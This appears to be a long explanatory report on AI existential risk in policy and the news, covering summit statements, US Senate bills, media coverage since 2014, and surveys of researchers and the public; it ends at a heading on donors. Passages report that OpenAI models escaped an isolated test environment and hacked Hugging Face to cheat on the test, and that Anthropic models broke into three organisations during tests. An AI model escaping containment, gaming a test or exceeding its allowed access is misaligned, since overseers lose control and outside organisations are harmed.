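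The summit statements have become less alarming over time, and a wider group of countries has come to sign them. At Bletchley in 2023, governments wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At Seoul the next year, ministers mentioned AI that might "evade human oversight". The 2025 Paris statement focused on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. At New Delhi in 2026, both the United States and China endorsed a declaration that was mainly about sharing the benefits of AI.

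The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN in September to regulate the technology they are building, according to an Associated Press report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026). Some world leaders called that week for AI development to slow down. In *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wrote that the situation "requires practical solutions".

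### Bills in the US Congress

National laws can be stricter than anything countries agree on together, and American laws would reach most of the leading AI companies. Three bills in the US Senate refer to superintelligence:

| Bill | Introduced by | Main proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley, September 2025 | Federal testing of advanced AI before release | Not passed; sent to the Commerce Committee |
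| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | Bernie Sanders, March 2026 | No new AI data centres until Congress passes safety laws | Not passed; sent to the Commerce Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders, with Greg Casar in the House, September 2026 | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development | Not passed |

Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists two cosponsors for Hawley's bill, a Democrat and a Republican. The bill defines superintelligence and would make developers submit their systems to a Department of Energy testing programme. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would take the cruder approach of stopping data centre construction to press Congress to regulate AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against existential risks from AI.

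The bill that Sanders and Casar summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* goes much further. It would create a cabinet-level agency to write safety rules, monitor advanced AI and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The pause would last until the agency was running and had rules in place. Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The law would also require American diplomats to seek agreements banning superintelligence worldwide, similar to Scher and colleagues' agreement.

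Sanders and Casar fault AI companies for recent failures. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites cases in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' computers, and notes that all three developers had promised to pause under certain conditions if their safeguards fell behind. These incidents are good evidence that developers do not fully control their systems, but weaker evidence of extinction risk, because the systems involved were far from able to cause extinction.

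The bill's main weakness is its definition of superintelligence, which sets a much lower threshold than usual by covering AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also ban AI with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI.

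Because the ban depends on what a system can do, developers might discover only after training that they had built something illegal. A limit on the computing power used in training avoids this problem, since a company knows in advance how large its training run will be. But such a limit can forbid harmless models and permit dangerous ones.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said that the most likely outcome on the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously, but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". According to Casar, some opponents, including people in the technology industry, reject a compulsory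 American pause unless other countries also agree to one.

Cappelletti gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. In November Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. Any of the three bills that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

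## How did it become mainstream news?

Existential risk from AI reached a mass audience in 2014, largely because Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking talked about it. Neither was an AI researcher, but editors knew readers would recognise their names.

### Famous names

Hawking came first, with *Stephen Hawking*, an opinion piece for the Independent that May. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) began with *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film about AI then in cinemas. They argued that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", and complained that hardly anyone outside CSER, FHI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute was doing serious research on the danger. Three of the four authors sat on CSER's advisory board (University of Cambridge, 2014), and one of them, Max Tegmark, was a founder of the Future of Life Institute. People close to the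 institutes were therefore involved in the coverage from the start.

Musk's best-known warning seems to have been unplanned. At a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, an audience member asked him about AI, and he guessed that it was probably "our biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He also compared building it to summoning a demon. The Washington Post reported the remark, Time retold the Post's story in Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014), and Fortune republished Time's version. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* explained the interest by saying that "the world listens" when a technology pioneer like Musk worries.

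Hawking's most quoted warning also came up in passing, when the BBC asked him that December about an upgrade to his speech software, which used a basic form of AI. He replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* balanced his warning with the view of Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time".

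Bostrom was much less famous, but both Musk and Bill Gates had recommended *Superintelligence*. In November 2015 the New Yorker published *The Doomsday Invention*, a long profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015). It explained the intelligence explosion to people who would never have read the book, alongside details of his daily life. It also reported that many leading AI researchers found his views implausible, at a time when AI systems could "barely guide robots to open doors". Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the debate was really about religion.

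### The spring of 2023

ChatGPT made the subject easier to report, since millions of readers had used the technology. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause became news later that month. More than a thousand people had signed it, but reporters led with the best-known signatories. Reuters published *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023), and Fortune published *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023).

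The same day, Time published an article by Yudkowsky, who thought a pause was far too little. He wrote that if development continued "everyone will die", and that governments should be willing to bomb data centres to stop it. As an outside contributor, he could make a prediction that Time's news staff could hardly have made in their own voice. A reporter then raised the article at a White House press briefing. That spring the Financial Times also ran an essay by the investor Ian Hogarth on the race to "God-like AI". Hogarth said it was the most-read story on the newspaper's website the day it ran.

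On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who had done much of the early work on neural networks, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His resignation gave reporters an event to cover and an inventor who doubted his own invention. Other outlets dropped some of the story's qualifications when they retold it. Hinton had told the Times that a *part* of him regretted his life's work, but Fortune (2023) wrote that he regretted it, because of how people might misuse AI. By the end of the month, Newser's *In 22 Words, Tech Leaders Warn of Colossal AI Risks* reported that he had left because he felt Google had thrown caution to the wind. Hinton had already said publicly that he did not leave to criticise Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

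The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on 30 May. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that he kept it to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about the details could all sign. He did not want to add a long list of proposals because that "dilutes the message". The statement was also short enough for any news outlet to print in full.

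Few people at the leading AI companies signed the pause letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) pointed out how unusual it was for executives to warn of grave risks from a technology they were racing to build.

### How newsrooms reported the statement

The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Top AI Scientists Warn*, put scientists first. The New York Times put the industry first, as did Zahn's (2023) ABC News report, *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*. O'Brien's (2023) Associated Press report, *Experts*, named both groups in its opening sentence.

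| Who wrote it | Who gives the warning | How the opening describes the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | "Distinguished AI scientists", then the heads of the major AI companies | A risk of extinction "on scale with nuclear war" |
| Roose, New York Times | "A group of industry leaders" | AI "might one day pose an existential threat" |
| O’Brien, Associated Press | "Scientists and tech industry leaders" | "Perils" that AI poses to humankind |
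| Zahn, ABC News | "Hundreds of business leaders and public figures" | "The threat of mass extinction" |

Leading with executives made the story more surprising, but it also made the warning look more like a company announcement. Readers who suspected the companies of advertising their products' power might have judged the warning differently if they had read about Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first.

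Some reports also claimed more than the statement did. *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter* said that AI could create "as high a risk" of killing off humankind as nuclear war. The signatories had agreed only that the danger deserved priority alongside nuclear war, which someone could believe while thinking AI much less likely to cause extinction. The Center's own headline, which included the phrase "on scale with nuclear war", made the mistake easy to make. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, printed the sentence for readers of Entrepreneur and added "Yikes". He also listed journalists and policymakers among the signatories, perhaps because the Center had said it wanted those groups to discuss the risk.

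Roose's report was more careful. He included the views of sceptics who thought AI was too immature to threaten humanity, and wrote that researchers sometimes "stop short of explaining" how the worst outcomes would happen.

In June, Time put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, with the letters A and I highlighted in the last word. Editors had good commercial reasons for such choices. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes Guardian writer Steve Rose as saying that his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as the one on best cases. Ryan Heath, then a reporter at Axios, gave a more principled reason for reporting bad news, saying that congratulating a company on great AI doesn't hold anyone to account.

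### A book with a blunt title

By 2025, warnings from AI experts were no longer new. On 16 September, Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and it reached the New York Times bestseller list. The plain title was part of MIRI's strategy. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog widely read by people who worry about AI, campaigners disagree about publicity. Some think moderate language keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to a plain one.

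A book also brings in literary editors and reviewers, who would not normally cover AI research. Reviewers disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. *Book Review*, in the specialist AI newsletter Transformer, said it should be a wake-up call but called it "a chore to read". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent".

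The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* objected to reviewing such a book as a cultural event, arguing that the only question that matters is whether its central claim is true. David Shariatmadari (2025) tried to do both in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. He reminded readers that Yudkowsky had once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but added that a "serial doom-monger" can "still be right".

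Each wave of publicity helped the next. The publisher's description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens with the 2023 statement and advertises that the New Yorker and the Guardian listed the book among the year's best. Reviews continued for months. In December, Lawfare, a site about law and national security, published a review by Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. By then there were enough specialist writers to review the coverage as well as the book. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, the blogger thezvi judged a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky "mostly accurate", but unlikely to tell regular readers of the blog anything new.

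### From predictions to events

In July 2026 reporters had a specific incident to cover, with a victim and a complaint to the police. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that it had been hit by an unusually automated cyberattack. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, in what it called a "highly isolated environment". In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reported in Time that the models found a previously unknown flaw in a service for downloading approved software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face for information that would help them cheat on the test.

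When the story broke, people who had warned about AI for years became useful sources for reporters. An Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), called it a "told-you-so moment" for them and quoted Soares, who thought it was a "warning shot". The report also quoted John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who pointed out that OpenAI needed to raise money and that its investors take stories of dangerous models as evidence that the models are powerful.

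The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) surveys the coverage and shows that journalists drew different lessons. The Economist saw a sign that AI was starting to exceed people's control. TechCrunch blamed a "very human mistake" in building the test environment, and ZDNET wrote that the models had done "exactly what [they were] designed to do". The Atlantic concluded that hospitals, banks and power grids run on vulnerable code. Only The Economist's reading is close to the argument about existential risk.

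On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and the headlines varied again. Sinkewicz (2026) used the mild verb "accessed" in Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*, while the Associated Press used "hacked". ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) added that they had done so "on their own". "Escaped" fits OpenAI's case much better. Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, explained that OpenAI's models had broken out of isolation, while Anthropic described its own case as a containment failure, in which people had not properly sealed the test environment.

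Reporters still depended on the companies for these stories. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reported for the Associated Press that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion, so without Anthropic's announcement there would probably have been no story. Booth found that no law had compelled OpenAI to disclose its incident either. Recent laws in California and New York require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Reporters with good contacts can sometimes find out more, as when an OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents "have been happening for a while".

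### Did reporters ask who was behind the warnings?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher on technology coverage, argues in the Freethink article that reporters repeated predictions of doom without explaining where they came from. Many of the people who made these predictions belonged to effective altruism or to the rationalist community, a movement to improve reasoning that formed around Yudkowsky's writing and the LessWrong forum. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds that person's work.

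Roose's report on the 2023 statement supports her complaint. It describes the Center for AI Safety only as a nonprofit, and mentions neither effective altruism nor Open Philanthropy, which had given the Center millions of dollars. But other reporters did ask about funding. Within two days of its first story on the pause letter, Reuters published *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which named the Musk Foundation as a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. Reuters had to correct the story, which at first called the foundation the *primary* donor.

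Reuters also contacted researchers whose work the letter cited. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote one of the papers, said the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and served the interests of the institute's supporters. Shiri Dori-Hacohen complained that other important risks "don't receive the same kind of Hollywood-level attention". Tegmark replied that both short-term and long-term risks should be taken seriously, and that Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

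Readers should know about such ties so they can judge whether a source has an interest in the answer. But the ties don't show that a warning is wrong, and they explain some warnings better than others. Hinton had long thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away, and changed his mind after seeing what the new language models could do.

The dramatic stories were also a small part of AI news. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen accepts that some reporters were preoccupied with killer robots, but finds that coverage mostly followed the industry and was positive about its products.

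### The science-fiction problem

People who worried about AI had the opposite complaint, that journalists would not take the subject seriously. Some of the coverage in 2014 supports this. Rappler compared Hawking's warning to the *Terminator* films. In *Stephen Hawking*, an article in the magazine Dazed, Tsjeng (2014) joked that in a hundred years Siri, Apple's voice assistant, might be "harvesting your grandchildren as fuel cells". Khatchadourian thought both sides had suffered because they argued on blogs and in the popular press instead of in refereed journals, so the headlines were about either doom or a reprieve from it.

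People worried about AI were partly responsible, since Hawking and colleagues had used a Hollywood film to introduce the subject. Benj Edwards, who covers AI for the technology site Ars Technica, told Weiss-Blatt that audiences raised on such films were "primed and conditioned" to expect AI to take over. A picture of a *Terminator* robot can therefore attract readers while giving them a reason to laugh the story off. Either way, they don't learn why anyone thinks AI would be hard to control.

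In 2026, journalists still compared AI to science fiction, but now to suggest that the fiction was becoming real. The New York Times article *OpenAI Says Its A.I. Models Went Rogue and Attacked a Digital Library* (Conger, 2026) referred to the "science-fiction potential" that AI companies had warned would soon become real. The Associated Press began its report by calling the hack the kind of development "once seen only in science fiction".

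## How prominent is it in the news, and does the coverage match expert opinion?

Stories about AI destroying humanity have reached magazine covers and the bestseller list, but they are only a small part of what journalists write about AI. Researchers have measured this through content analysis, which means sorting a sample of texts into fixed categories and counting the texts in each. It is harder to say whether the coverage matches what AI researchers think, because their survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

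### How often do articles mention it?

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, made the broadest count. They searched a global news database for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that used any of 41 AI-related terms. They kept only national news outlets, dropped those known for conspiracy theories or satire, and downloaded every article they could, which left 42,853 articles from 27 countries.

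GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's language models, then did the reading. It found 16,312 articles that described at least one negative effect of AI, summarised each effect and assigned it to a category. An article could count towards several categories:

| Category | Share of articles describing a negative effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election misinformation, damage to journalism |
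| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, discrimination, breach of copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, abusive messages |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Use of energy and water |

Existential risk ranks fifth of the six, with about 1,180 articles. That is less than 3% of the AI articles in the sample, since most of them described no harm.

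The ranking is less informative than it looks. Allaham and colleagues began with twelve categories and dropped half because GPT-4o missed too many relevant examples. These included concentration of power and AI system failures, so existential risk could rank anywhere from fifth to eleventh on the full list. The categories also differ greatly in breadth. "Societal" covers everything from unemployment to faked campaign videos, so it was almost bound to come first. Yet economic harm alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles, more than three times as many as existential risk, so narrower categories would not have changed the basic result.

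Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning ones. Mentions were most common in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and least common in Africa.

Another study by the same three researchers used different categories, none of them specifically about existential risk, so the results do not show it separately. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared 12,385 articles about AI's negative effects from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, over the same period. Its seven categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks. Articles about extinction fall under the category for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, together with articles about chatbots whose safeguards are easy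 to break.

This mixed category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones, but these figures don't separate out the articles about extinction. In their coverage of AI safety, left-leaning American outlets concentrated on unreliable products, while right-leaning ones concentrated on AI that might kill everyone or escape human control. Two newspapers could therefore have the same share of articles in this category while warning their readers about different dangers.

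National differences were larger for more ordinary harms. Social, economic and environmental damage appeared in 44.6% of South African articles but only 25.1% of Israeli ones. American outlets' political leanings also affected what they meant by misuse of AI. Some right-leaning outlets feared that governments would use AI to promote left-wing views, while some left-leaning outlets feared that it would spread far-right conspiracy theories.

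For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students code by hand 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal that had AI as a central topic. Nine in ten focused on the present. Only "a few articles" mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses. The most common complaint, found in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough.

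Although this study came out in 2026, the newspaper articles it covers date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Leading American newspapers were then covering AI as a fairly specialised subject, and they may cover it quite differently now.

Existential fears can also affect how journalists write without being the main subject of many articles. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of how the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo covered AI from June 2020 to September 2023. Comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three. A count of article topics might miss such comparisons when they are brief, even if readers remember them. The newspapers tended to treat AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, which Magalhães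 and Smit call "open-ended technological inevitability". Magalhães thinks this served the interests of large technology companies, because it left too little space for people who wanted to resist the technology.

### What changed after ChatGPT?

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release, drawn from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. They used software to label the kinds of situation each sentence about AI described, such as someone giving a warning or being at risk. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after the release.

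The share of articles with language about danger rose modestly, but the sites were also publishing far more about AI. The sample grew from 132 articles a month to 842, and the number with language about danger grew from about 50 a month to about 377, a more than sevenfold increase. Regular news readers would have noticed many more warnings, even though the typical article had changed much less.

Danger covers far more than extinction, so two people read 200 of the relevant sentences from each period to find out what the danger was. The share in which AI was the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% according to one reader, and from 31% to 67.5% according to the other. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute this partly to stories about fraud and abuse, which new text-generating tools had made easier. Vague warnings about the "dangers of AI" also roughly doubled, to about three in ten of the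 sentences. Some of these may have been about extinction, but others could have been about almost any other danger.

Researchers at the University of Málaga got a more mixed result in *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study of 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers over the same twelve months. They built an index of "AI anxiety", meant to measure how far headlines portray AI as an alien force, independent of people and hard to understand. After ChatGPT's release, the index rose by 61% in regional newspapers but fell by 7% in national ones.

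### Why do the warnings seem so common?

Many of the outlets that made the subject famous are missing from the largest samples. Software cannot easily read articles behind a paywall, so Allaham and colleagues mostly analysed free ones. Ryazanov and colleagues left out the New York Times and the Washington Post for the same reason. Yet the New York Times broke the news of Hinton's resignation and gave prominent coverage to the 2023 statement on extinction.

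Counting articles also gives a cover story about the end of humanity the same weight as a short item about a new chatbot, although far more people will see and remember the cover. Averages hide timing too. Existential risk was briefly one of the biggest stories about AI in the spring of 2023, but those few weeks have little effect on an average taken over nearly three years.

Coverage may also have changed since researchers collected these samples. None of them goes beyond October 2024, so they miss the reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the AI break-ins of 2026. Articles about the break-ins would be hard to classify, because a coder could reasonably put a story about a model that escapes from a test and attacks a company under either cyberattacks or loss of control.

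### Do stories about extinction distract people?

The distraction argument supposes that stories about existential risk make readers care less about AI's present problems. If so, even rare stories could do harm. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns.

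Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophic risks, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, they were much more worried about the immediate harms.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. But participants saw only a few headlines, and the critics are concerned about years of coverage. The critics are also concerned about politicians' time and research money, which are limited. A legislature that spends a month on extinction has a month less for discrimination, even if voters can worry about both.

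### Asking researchers for a probability

In January 2024 many news outlets reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from a survey AI Impacts had carried out the previous autumn. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They offered to pay respondents, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

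The survey asked what probability respondents put on AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions:

| Cause and period | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future advances in AI, at any time | 5% |
| Future advances in AI, within the next hundred years | 5% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 10% |

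Loss of control is only one way AI could bring about such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered each version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result shows how rough the estimates are. Perhaps respondents found the danger easier to imagine when the question included how it might happen.

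AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that people would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. He thought that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

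Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her invitation, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, where researchers are more likely to study present harms.

Dietterich's point about assuming that such a machine will exist applies to only part of the survey. The three versions of the question in the table don't include that assumption. Respondents answered them much the same way as a separate question that did, in which the median respondent gave "extremely bad" outcomes a 5% chance.

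AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives two reasons to doubt that people who feared AI were more likely to take part: the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The median answer was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of superhuman machines, the same as for everyone else.

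This is good evidence that people devoted to AI safety did not produce the result. But it also supports another of Dietterich's objections, that most respondents did not carefully analyze the risk. Some of the people behind the 5% figure could not remember ever thinking about the subject. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, accepts that the forecasts are probably not very reliable. She thinks they are still useful because they disprove the claim that nobody working in AI is worried.

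### Asking what worries them most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", instead of asking for probabilities. In June and July 2024 they sent their survey to 99,516 people, picked at random from people who had recently published AI papers. They analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which answered this question. One member of the team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, sometimes putting an answer in more than one.

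| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, with about 126 people naming it. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, calls this a "clear corrective to the media hype". After reading and sorting the answers, Karanam had the impression that researchers' worries were much more varied and immediate than those in the headlines. But the content analyses do not show media full of stories about extinction, so there may be less hype to correct than Karanam thinks.

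Definitions matter here as much as they do in studies of the news. O'Donovan and colleagues have separate categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, general fears about safety, and human disempowerment. If they had combined these with existential risk, the total could have reached 12%, more than any single category in the table. But combining categories would also have raised the totals for other concerns. Almost 25% of the answers mentioned some kind of misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI.

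The two teams also disagree about the response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, the share of invited people who *started* the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, roughly the share whose answers O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. Both figures are well below the 15% response rate for AI Impacts' own survey, and the London team did not pay anyone to respond. A low rate leaves more room for the people who answered to differ from those who did not, though it does not prove the results wrong.

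O'Donovan and colleagues in turn criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters. They argue that a single probability hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. Views varied in their own survey, where 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% to 1%).

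### One profession, several headlines

The results of the two surveys are compatible. A researcher can think AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and still worry most about fraud, because fraud is already happening.

| Who answered | What the survey asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and a journal, 2023 | The probability that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad | Median of 5% or 10% |
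| 3,718 authors of AI papers, 2024 | The one thing about AI that most worries them | 3.4% named existential risk |
| 111 AI experts | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | The probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median of 25% |

A reporter could use these figures to write that half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe, that only 3% put extinction first, or that most experts think their colleagues should be concerned. All three statements would be accurate, but each would give readers a very different idea of what experts believe.

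The 111 experts answered a question that was much easier to agree with than the others. Someone can think a catastrophe very unlikely and still agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, just as engineers should be concerned about bridges collapsing. Only 21% of these experts had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main ideas behind the fear that AI would resist being switched off. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to look them up.

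The 25% figure comes from attendees of a summit on existential risk who agreed to make their answers public. Most had presumably chosen to work in this field because they thought the danger was serious, so a high figure is unsurprising. The question did not mention AI, so the answers could include nuclear war or an engineered disease. Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, so even people who work on these dangers full time disagree widely about their size.

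Estimates also depend heavily on how severe a disaster the question describes. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey on the chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 70%. A single plane crash can kill more than 50 people, so experts can think such an event likely without expecting anything close to extinction.

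Journalists and researchers seem to rank AI's harms in a fairly similar order. Both mention misuse, misinformation and jobs much more often than extinction. The percentages are not comparable, because an article can mention several harms, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for only one. Journalists also probably should not divide their attention according to researchers' main worries. If half of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed think there is at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, it does not seem excessive for one in fourteen articles about AI's harms to mention extinction.

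The mismatch is easier to see in individual stories, because reporters who quote a few prominent people can make a profession look united when its members disagree widely.

### What does the public think?

Members of the public are more pessimistic about AI than the people who study or build it. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics:

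| View | AI researchers, 2024 | British public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not, or will not, have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

The public and the researchers agreed more about possible harms. Both ranked disinformation, the use of personal data without consent and cybercrime highest. The public's next concern was worse customer service, and the researchers' was that people would spend less time with one another.

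In 2025, the Pew Research Center reported a similar difference in the United States between the public and 1,013 AI experts. It found that 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. But both groups wanted more regulation.

Polls find much more worry about extinction when they ask about it directly. In April 2023, shortly after the letter calling for a pause, the polling company YouGov asked American adults how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. People who say they are "somewhat concerned" when a pollster raises the subject may rarely think about it otherwise, and the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried more about immediate harms.

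Many experts see danger in AI despite their greater optimism. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared their views with the public's. About 41% of the scientists expected both high risks and high benefits from AI, almost twice the share among the public.

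## How much have funders and a small founding community shaped the subject?

A few wealthy donors have paid for much of the research on existential risk from AI, and recently for some of the journalism. Most of them came to the subject through effective altruism or the circle around Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Critics suspect that the donors' money and the founders' beliefs have determined what people study and what they conclude.

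### The donors

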